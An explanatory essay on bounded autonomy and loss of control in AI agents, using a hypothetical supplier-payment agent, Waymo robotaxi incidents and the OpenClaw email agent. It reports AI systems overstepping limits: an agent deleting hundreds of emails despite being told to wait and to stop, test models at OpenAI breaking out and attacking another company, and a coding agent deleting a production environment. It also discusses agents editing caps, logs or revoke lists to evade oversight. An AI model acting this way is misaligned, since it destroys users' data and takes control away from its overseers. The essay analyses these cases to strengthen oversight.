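# Bounded Autonomy and Loss of Control in AI Systems

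## What autonomy within limits and loss of control mean

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, over many steps, towards a goal someone has given it. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one if it has a web browser, a code editor or a login to the company's bank and carries on by itself until the job is done. Firms let such agents run for hours without anyone checking each step. This need not be reckless, just as it need not be reckless to give an employee a payment card with a spending limit. Bounded autonomy means that an agent acts without constant supervision within defined limits, and that people can stop it and change the limits. Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

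People feared losing control of machines before computers existed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces this fear to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited in a piece published after his death. The discussion stayed hypothetical for a long time. Then Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported in TIME that models under test at OpenAI had broken out of the test and attacked another company, a serious breach with limited immediate consequences. Whether that was a loss of control depends on the definition, and definitions vary widely.

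### Limits, oversight and control

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of what AI provably cannot do, defines A as controlling B if A can influence B so as to bring about the states of the world that A wants. A does not have to watch B, so someone who sets an oven timer and goes to bed still controls the oven. The survey adds that such control does not ensure safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

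A *stated limit* is an instruction that people rely on the model to follow, usually given in its prompt (the text it starts from). "Do not email anyone outside the firm" is a stated limit. An *enforced limit* holds whatever the model chooses because something outside the model imposes it, such as a mail server that refuses outside addresses or an agent account that lacks a permission. An *overstep* is an action outside the authority that people gave the system, whether or not it does harm. *Human oversight* is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, and intervene in time. A complete log that nobody can follow lets people see what the system does, but not understand it or intervene in time.

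*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports a similar division among proposals for controlling machines far more intelligent than people. Capability control restricts what the machine can do, using closed environments, off-switches and tripwires. Motivational control tries to build a machine that has no motive to do harm. An enforced limit is capability control on a small scale, while a stated limit depends entirely on the model's disposition to comply. Yampolskiy adds that researchers generally regard capability control as a temporary measure against a superintelligence. For an agent that pays invoices, however, it seems the more reliable protection, provided the agent cannot alter it.

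### How much people hand over

Discussions of autonomous AI often conflate how much people have delegated to a system with whether they can take it back. A firm can delegate a great deal and still keep close control, or delegate one small task and find that it can't take that task back.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a useful scale for how much is delegated. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the original request, whether a person or another agent. Each of the five levels is named after the role left to the user. The paper illustrates all five with one agent that helps produce a research report on generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level.

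| Level | The user is | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on request | runs the whole job and makes the plan |
| 2 | a collaborator | drafts a plan and works in parallel with the user | edits plan and work directly, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | a consultant | plans and carries out the work, asking for advice and preferences | can pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
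| 4 | an approver | works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | approves or refuses, and supplies passwords |
| 5 | an observer | makes every decision and works around obstacles | can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The essay's main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background without supervision. Feng and colleagues use a different word, agency, for the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Giving an agent more tools increases its agency.

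The claim seems right, and it matters for blame, because if an agent ran unsupervised, somebody chose to let it. It is harder to apply in practice. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding help round by round until it reaches a pass mark. The help it needed determines its level. An agent that never asks for anything but does the job badly would fail the early rounds and be rated below the level it was designed for, so the measurement partly reflects capability. An agent's level in use can also differ from its level on paper. At level 4, an approver who approves everything is in effect an observer, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent such "meaningless rubber stamping".

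The levels also do not rank agents by danger. In one of the paper's examples, a level 5 agent earns money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails to because it needs a user to click once to approve. The paper judges their risks to be similar, since any user can provide that click.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent differently, as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that nobody should build one, and prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people retain some control. Their definition depends on whether constraints remain, regardless of the user's role. A level 5 agent inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems, could therefore count as fully autonomous for Feng and colleagues but not for Mitchell and colleagues.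 Feng and colleagues think that careful development of level 5 agents may be justifiable in a sandbox.

People can also let an AI system decide what they want. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control on this basis, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway if that is where it happens to be.
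- Under implicit control it applies some common sense and pulls over at the first safe spot.
- Under aligned control it works from a model of the passenger's intention, infers a need for a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no command at all, and takes the passenger to a gym because exercise would do the passenger good.

Each step down the list makes the car less likely to interpret an order too literally, but harder to predict. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe this as a trade-off between safety and control. They rename aligned control "intention-based" to distinguish it from the wider idea of AI alignment, and they treat full delegation as a loss of control because the system no longer follows anyone's commands or intentions. They illustrate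 a flaw in explicit control with the order "Disobey my orders", which no system can fully carry out. Most agents now in use work somewhere in the middle of the list, so some guessing at what people meant is normal and doesn't indicate a problem.

### Whether people can take it back

Even a level 5 agent, to which the user has delegated everything, has an off-switch. If the switch works, the user can take back control immediately. Loss of control concerns cases where the switch fails and people's other attempts to regain control fail too.

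The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) gives the reference definition of loss of control: one or more general-purpose AI systems run outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". If a thief hijacks an agent, the thief controls it, so on a strict reading the theft does not qualify. The difficulty of recovery matters more. If an agent ignores its instructions for an afternoon, until an engineer cuts its access, the report treats this as unintended behaviour, a reliability problem, and reserves "loss of control" for much worse cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* builds its whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Responders can plan for a recovery that is only costly. If recovery is impossible, the new state lasts indefinitely, though the paper notes that this need not mean extinction.

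Other definitions are less strict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes close to the strict version, with "no clear path to regaining control". In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) considers only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, not whether they could regain control. Uuk and colleagues require only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer it. A system that disobeyed for one afternoon might count as loss of control under either of these last two definitions. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, grades loss of control in three degrees instead of setting a single threshold.

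Although they disagree about the current situation, all sides name roughly the same three conditions for loss of control: a system capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability, and an environment that gives it the chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. In September the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, announced that all three conditions had occurred together over the summer in a real system at OpenAI. The report had treated such behaviour as a laboratory matter, and the announcement makes that view out of date. It does not establish a loss of control in the strict sense, since people stopped the activity, and the panel does not predict a severe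 one.

The definitions also differ on what the system has to do. In *active* loss of control, the system works against or around oversight, while in *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the passive form as the delegation of important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee meaningfully. The 2026 edition limits its chapter to the active form and mentions the passive one in a footnote, whereas the Singapore paper includes both. Passive loss deserves more than a footnote because it can happen even with an obedient system and a working off-switch, if nobody is left who would know when to use the switch.

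In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw a related contrast between an agent that escapes its environment and gathers resources and one that an institution has properly authorised but that drifts past its intended parameters. They point out that the drifting agent needs only existing capabilities. They also found, from interviews with practitioners, that oversight weakens as agents prove useful, because operators read the output less critically and lose track of what the agent has done.

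Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives a given party intends. Uuk and colleagues note that a system perfectly aligned with its developers would stay controllable, but that people might also control a misaligned one with sufficient safeguards. Limits are worth having because they might keep a misaligned system under control.

### An agent that pays suppliers

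A hypothetical firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers from an account holding 80,000 euros. The agent may pay only companies on a list, up to 500 euros per payment and 5,000 euros a day, and the bank's software enforces these limits. An accountant reads the log at the end of every second day and can revoke the agent's access immediately.

Let the agent go wrong just after a reading, in the most expensive way open to it. It makes ten pointless payments of 500 euros on the first day and ten more on the second. Then the accountant reads the log and stops it. The worst case is

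5,000 euros a day × 2 days = 10,000 euros,

and the money sits with known suppliers, whom the firm can ask to return it. The figure does not depend on how capable the model is or on why it went wrong. It does depend on details that look trivial. If the accountant reads the log at noon and the cap resets at midnight, the two days between readings touch three calendar days, and the worst case is 15,000.

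Suppose the daily cap is written in the prompt instead of enforced by the bank's software. The model may comply for years, and while it does, nothing changes. But 10,000 euros is no longer the worst case, only a forecast that depends on the model complying. If it doesn't comply, the payments stop only when the account is empty, so the worst case is now the full balance of 80,000 euros, or 160 payments of 500 euros. The accountant can still cut the agent off after two days, but by then the money may be gone.

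If the cap is put back in the software but the agent's account has permission to edit the settings, the limit looks enforced but is in effect only stated. It lasts only as long as the agent leaves it alone, so the worst case is again 80,000 euros. If the agent can also arrange an overdraft, the account balance no longer limits the loss. If it can edit the log or the list of people who can revoke its access, the two-day limit no longer holds either, because the accountant may see nothing wrong in the log or be unable to revoke access. With both limits gone, neither number in the multiplication is known, and nobody can work out a worst case.

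Only this last variant begins to resemble active loss of control, and the amount of money has little to do with it. An agent that has misspent 300 euros and that nobody can switch off is out of control, unlike an agent that does more damage by emptying the account before the accountant switches it off.

Passive loss of control doesn't require the agent to have extra permissions. If every limit stays in the bank's software but the accountant stops reading, the agent can misspend 5,000 × 365 = 1,825,000 euros in a year without ever exceeding a cap, as long as the firm keeps topping up the account. Careless reading has a similar but milder effect. If each reading has an even chance of catching the fault, the average loss doubles to 20,000 euros, and the loss exceeds 30,000 euros in one case out of eight.

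### The argument from correctability

One argument for drawing the central line at loss of control, rather than at some amount of damage, is that losing control removes the ordinary means of correcting mistakes. When an agent errs inside its limits, people can see the error, stop the agent, repair what it did and use what they learned to set a better limit. Bollinger and colleagues apply the point to regulation, arguing that rules can improve through experience of deployment only if people can recover from that experience, and loss of control may not be reversible. Yampolskiy reports an older version of the argument, in which people may get several tries at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest. Uuk and colleagues add that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

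The argument rests on assumptions that can fail independently. One is that the limits hold whatever the model does, as the bank's cap did but the limit in the prompt did not. Another is that somebody notices when control is lost. Verma (2026) doubts that this is true today, arguing in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

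Someone must then be able and willing to stop the system, and people who can stop a useful system may not want to. The effects must also be reversible, or at least bearable. The argument is weakest on this last condition. Bollinger and colleagues recount how, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Service was restored, but if the same kind of mistake had killed somebody, no amount of control afterwards could have corrected it. Irreversible harm can happen while the system is within its limits and its overseers are doing their jobs, so the argument cannot show that loss of control is the only danger, or always the worst.

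According to the UN panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, stopping the activity at OpenAI does not demonstrate that humans will retain control over more capable agents. People who correct today's systems nonetheless tend to assume that they will manage with the next ones.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to this whole framing. They argue that talk of "loss of control" turns a company's failure of oversight into a technical mystery and pushes well-tested corporate liability aside. The argument from correctability still holds, since a system that nobody can stop is a problem whoever is to blame. But their warning about vocabulary is fair, because an account of an incident that begins with what the model did leaves out the people who decided what it could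 reach.

Six questions test the premises on a particular system or incident:

1. What limits did people set, and who set them?
2. What enforced the limits?
3. Did the system keep to them?
4. Who noticed a problem, and how soon?
5. Could people stop the system?
6. Could anyone undo the effects?

An agent can overstep its limits without people losing control of it. If somebody noticed within the hour, cut the agent's access and restored what it had changed, the system was under control throughout, even though it behaved badly. The supplier agent whose log nobody reads is the opposite case, because it keeps to every limit but nobody notices what it does.

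## Driverless taxis: unsupervised driving inside a defined domain

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers without anyone at the wheel or monitoring each turn. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs them in 15 American cities (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). They are a more mature case of bounded autonomy than any software agent, partly because their limits are public. A permit specifies where they may drive, and regulators have both widened and narrowed Waymo's permits.

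### Level 4, the domain and the safe stop

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5 by how the work is divided between driver and system. Up to level 2, a human driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the system drives alone, but a person must take over when it signals for help. At level 4, which includes Waymo's taxis, nobody needs to stand by because the system also handles its own failures. Level 5 removes level 4's limits on place and conditions. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, much as developers choose the autonomy of a software agent.

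A level 4 system drives only inside its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which its makers designed it. These can include places, speeds, weather, times of day and types of road. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Level 4 can be easier to reach in a restricted domain. Airport shuttles on closed tracks reached it decades ago, because hardly anything unexpected happens there.

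SAE International expects a level 4 system to enforce its own domain. The car can easily enforce geographic limits by comparing its position with a map. Limits based on conditions that change during a trip, such as heavy rain or faded lane markings, are harder to enforce because the system itself has to determine whether it can go on. Similarly, a rule against entering closed lanes holds only if the car detects that a lane is closed. Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving software generates against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that fail. This is a second barrier, but it presumably can't block a path into a closed lane if nothing on board has detected the closure.

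When the car can't continue, it must reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Ideally the car pulls onto the shoulder, switches on its hazard lights and summons help. But the definition also allows it to stop in its lane, which mattered a great deal in San Francisco.

### What remote staff do

Remote staff help when a car meets a situation it cannot manage, but they do not watch each car continuously. SAE International calls this remote assistance. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new route around unexpected roadworks. The car still does all the steering and braking. When a person does these from a distance, SAE International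 calls it remote driving and does not count it as automation.

A car is also not strictly bound to follow an assistant's advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith says a car might find every suggestion from its assistants unacceptable and stay put.

### Who may widen the domain

To widen its domain in California, Waymo needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether the cars may drive in the new area, and from the California Public Utilities Commission, which must clear the paid service. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how slow this process can be. The commission approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County in 2023, in parts of Los Angeles in 2024, and in San José in 2025. The DMV approved further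 areas in northern and southern California on 21 November 2025, but the commission did not clear paid rides there until 14 August 2026, after asking Waymo for more information about unaccompanied children and major disruptions.

San Diego's transit operator had protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and that cities should have a say in whether the taxis come. The commission's staff ruled both points outside the scope of the procedure. However, under rules that the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local officials can electronically close an emergency area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The same rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires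 it.

The system cannot change its own limit, just as the supplier agent cannot change its cap in the bank's software. Here, the firm that would profit from a looser limit cannot change it either.

### The safety record

Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Waymo says the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of that month. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of a predicted 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024.

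The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, which Waymo adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the any-injury benchmark to account for a federal estimate that 32% of such crashes go unreported. This correction favours Waymo, but even without it, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be 74% fewer than the benchmark of about 696.

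These are a company's figures about its own product, but an outside comparison also favors the driverless cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that police would probably have recorded. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the average driver's car may be old and lack modern safety aids. That objection is fair for someone choosing between taking a robotaxi and buying a new car.

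Crash figures are even less complete as a measure of whether the cars stay within their limits, since a fleet that rarely crashes can still exceed them often. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, where the cars had the most trouble in 2026. Crash counts also leave out incidents such as an ambulance getting stuck behind a stalled taxi, or a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

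### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests led to a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

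According to the local transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a city hearing the following March, more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, uses Waymo's data to give a slightly different count of nearly 1,600 stoppages lasting at least two minutes. One car could account for several of those stoppages.

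Suppose, as a hypothetical example of how fast such a backlog can grow, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 36 requests a minute, cars barely wait. At 50, demand exceeds capacity by only a quarter, but the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are stopped in the road, and the newest faces a 15-minute wait. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo's real fleet because the company declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has per car. Smith suspects that poor sorting of the requests may have made things worse, and notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which may have kept some cars from reaching anyone.

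The cars seem to have stayed within their authority, since they were on streets where they had permission to drive and they requested help as designed. The fault was a badly set limit on what they could do without confirmation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo also kept control of the fleet in the strict sense, because it paused the service, directed the cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Oversight did fail in a narrower way, because people could not intervene in time for each car that was waiting for them. The ambulance's 40-minute delay could not be undone, even though the traffic cleared.

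The case also complicates the idea of an off-switch, because more than a thousand taxis caused harm by stopping in a blacked-out city. The usual assumption that stopping a machine makes it safe is roughly true for one taxi on a quiet street. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably level 3 and not level 4. The standard only partly supports this, since levels depend on the designer's intention and a stop in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition. Smith's other proposal, to change the definition so that it sets a minimum standard for the stop, seems stronger.

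### School buses and closed freeways

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and in December 2025 the company issued a recall, which for these cars means a software update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, reports that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine on 6 November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents dated from after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was running on every car.

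This was an overstep, even though Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, because nobody had authorised the cars to pass those buses. It is also a problem for the argument from correctability, because being able to correct a system does not guarantee that the correction works. People noticed the error, had full power to change the software and changed it, but the cars apparently kept making the same mistake.

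Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. By June 2026, its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones several times, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 of them. On 5 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures.

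Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. Days later it filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles, while a press report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy when it filed.

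Entering a closed lane is also an overstep, but the limit was poorly defined. The permit allowed freeways, and the exception for closed lanes depended on each car recognising cones and signs. The DMV replaced this with a much cruder rule that can be enforced with a map, but it also prevents all the freeway trips that would have gone well. Electronic closures of emergency areas have the same advantage, since a car can obey a boundary on its map without interpreting a police officer's hand signals. The state shrank the domain within six days of the incident on Route 101, so it is hard to call any of this a loss of control.

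### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A firm with thousands of general-purpose agents that request approval when unsure should face much the same backlog of requests as Waymo's remote staff. The requests will probably come in bursts, because copies of one model tend to become unsure about the same things at the same time.

The comparison fails for an agent with a computer and internet access, because such an agent can take many more kinds of action than a taxi can. A taxi can steer, accelerate and brake, and nearly all the harm it can cause depends on where it is and how fast it is going. Limits on place and speed therefore limit the damage, whatever the software does inside them. A car may meet an open-ended range of situations, as the construction zones showed, but it has few possible actions, so a separate system can check each one before the car carries it out. The agent's possible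 actions can't all be listed in advance, because it can write new programs and the effect of a single command depends on the systems that receive it. The supplier agent, which could only pay known companies small sums, was closer to a taxi than to an agent of this kind.

Stopping a taxi also differs from stopping an AI agent. A parked taxi may be in the way, but it does nothing further, whereas an agent's emails stay sent after somebody switches it off, and a program it started on another machine may keep running. Millions of similar trips allow a reasonable estimate of how often a taxi will crash, but an agent's failure rate can't be estimated the same way because its job and permissions may change from day to day.

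The incidents also show no sign of a car working against the people responsible for it. The cars misread a road or waited too long for an answer. Their record is therefore good evidence of how limits fail through error and overload, but it is almost no help in judging a system that looks for a way around them.

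## An email agent that was told to wait

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue asked an AI agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. According to TechBriefly (2026), her request ended with the words "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it to stop more than once from her phone, but it kept going. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut it down.

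The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that is not a Meta product. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes it as a personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It began as a hobby project and was released in November 2025 with few security controls. By default it has the same privileges as the computer account that installed it, so it can open any file its user can. It typically relies on an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, for reasoning.

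### What Yue lost, and why

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports "hundreds". LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says hundreds were deleted or archived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford told an industry congress the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Yue's most-read post, which Ahmed quotes, gives no number. A few hundred messages seems the most likely figure.

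Neither Ahmed nor the AI Incident Database reports whether Yue got the messages back. Much of the mail was probably recoverable. Archiving only moves a message out of the inbox, and Gmail, which LatestLY names as the service, normally keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days.

Yue had run the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox without problems. Her real inbox held far more mail, and she thinks the volume triggered *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including its instructions, the emails it has opened and the record of its actions. When the text exceeds the limit, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue's instruction to wait was among the older parts. If the summary left it out, the model continued tidying the inbox without that instruction.

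The agent's later claim to remember the instruction seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence. Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it replied that it did and had violated the rule, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The question itself contained the rule, so a model with no trace of the original instruction could have given the same answer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent also promised it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is about as unreliable as its claim to remember.

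The orders to stop were weak for a related reason. OpenClaw takes orders by chat, so a "stop" message goes to the same model as the original instruction and is another stated limit that works only if the model acts on it. Shutting the program down on the machine it ran on worked because that did not depend on the model's response.

The agent overstepped, but this was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because Yue regained control as soon as she reached the computer. It was partly luck that she noticed quickly. If she had been on a flight, the same fault could have emptied the inbox.

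Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Crawford used the case to warn of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame an algorithm for what they themselves set up. Nobody did that here, and Yue, if anything, took too much of the blame herself. She connected an agent that could delete email to an inbox she cared about, but the program's makers had chosen its permissive default settings. IMDA advises that taking on this kind of risk should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked defaults.

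### Which limits would have held

A stated limit can fail because the model disobeys the instruction or because the instruction is no longer in its input. Better training may reduce disobedience, but it cannot make the model follow an instruction it no longer has. An enforced limit holds in both cases because the mail service, or software between the agent and the mail, applies it.

A deployer can choose among several enforced limits, which differ considerably in how much they would have saved. Suppose an agent deletes one message a second, and its owner notices after one minute and needs three more to reach the computer.

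| What the owner had set up | Messages deleted |
|---|---|
| An instruction to wait, and nothing else | 240 |
| Access that expires after an hour | 240 |
| A remote stop that takes five seconds to use | 65 |
| A cap of 20 deletions an hour | 20 |
| Approval that the mail software enforces | 0 |
| Read-only access | 0 |

Read-only access was the best choice for Yue. She wanted a list of suggestions, which an agent can write without permission to delete emails. Having to delete them herself afterwards would have been a minor inconvenience. Read-only access does not remove the risk of leaks, because an agent that can read private mail can also leak it. IMDA points out that OpenClaw may send the emails it opens to the company that runs the model, without the user realising.

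If the agent also needs to delete messages, the next best choice is enforced approval, in which the mail software holds each deletion request until the owner confirms it. Yue had in effect written an approval rule, but only in the prompt. Enforced approval would have blocked the deletions on 23 February because Yue had approved nothing. It protects less well in everyday use if people confirm requests without reading them.

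Caps reduce damage but don't prevent it, and they have to limit the right quantity. The supplier agent's daily cap worked because its mistakes cost money. Deleting an email costs nothing, so a spending cap would have been useless here. A one-hour time limit wouldn't have helped either, because the agent needed only four minutes to do the damage.

With separate credentials, the agent has its own login instead of its owner's. Whether this would have prevented the deletions depends on what the login allowed. Yue could have given the agent read-only access and kept the right to delete for herself. If the login could delete, the deletions would have gone ahead, but she could have cancelled the login at the mail provider from her phone, without the agent's cooperation. This is one way to build a remote stop control. IMDA recommends putting stop controls, logs and network rules in a separate layer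 that the agent can neither reach nor change. Even a good remote stop only helps after somebody notices the problem, and by then 65 messages are gone in the example.

The weakness of enforced limits is that they are coarse. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues observe in *PAuth* that the usual permission systems on the web grant a type of action, such as transferring money, even when the user's task is only to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. This gives the agent more power than the task needs. They propose permissions that follow from the task itself. That should work well for the transfer to Bob, but it is harder to see how it would work for "tidy my inbox", which doesn't specify which messages to act on. If a model chooses the messages, the limit again depends partly on the model.

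### Singapore's framework, applied to the inbox

A month before Yue's accident, Singapore published official guidance on how to bound an agent before putting it to work, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's launch statement, describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework has four recommendations for organisations that build or buy agents: assess and bound the risks beforehand, make named people accountable, build in technical controls, and tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for.

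The part about bounding, which matters most for the inbox, separates an agent's *action-space*, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Yue had given OpenClaw a large action-space, since it could delete emails, but very little autonomy, since it was supposed to propose actions and wait. Only one sentence in its instructions kept its autonomy low. When that sentence was lost, the agent went from proposing to acting, although nobody had changed a setting. The distinction is useful, and Yue's case suggests choosing an agent's action-space as if its instructions might be lost.

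Under the framework, a failure does more harm if the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, can write as well as read, or can take actions that are hard to reverse. A failure becomes more likely as the agent gets more freedom, a more complex task, or more contact with outside systems that could feed it hostile text. Nearly all of these factors apply to a personal inbox. It is full of private information, strangers can send text to it, and this agent could alter it.

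The list does not mention the quantity of data, which Yue thinks caused the failure. IMDA says the list is not exhaustive, and it does include the number of steps in a task, which would have risen with the size of the inbox. Still, a careful deployer could have filled in the list for both the test inbox and the real one and got much the same answers.

The framework also tells organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. The revised version, which IMDA published in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, is clearer about how to enforce these checkpoints. Its general advice to deployers is to prefer limits imposed by software over limits written in a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, they should block the tool rather than just tell the agent not to use it. IMDA's OpenClaw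 case study, from the same month, warns that rules in prompts may be bypassed or "forgotten". The revised version also suggests refusing actions by default when the human supervisor cannot be reached, so an hour without a reply from Yue would have counted as a refusal.

The software firm Dayos, one of the companies in the revised version, set such bounds before its agent took over the internal IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were rated minor and fully reversible. The agent handles those alone, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For the middle 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

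The same scoring would set sensible limits on what the agent could do in the inbox. It could label and archive mail by itself, since anyone can reverse that in seconds. It could move messages to the bin only after Yue had approved a list, and it would be unable to empty the bin. Under those limits, when the agent lost the instruction to wait, it could only have mislabelled or wrongly archived some of Yue's mail.

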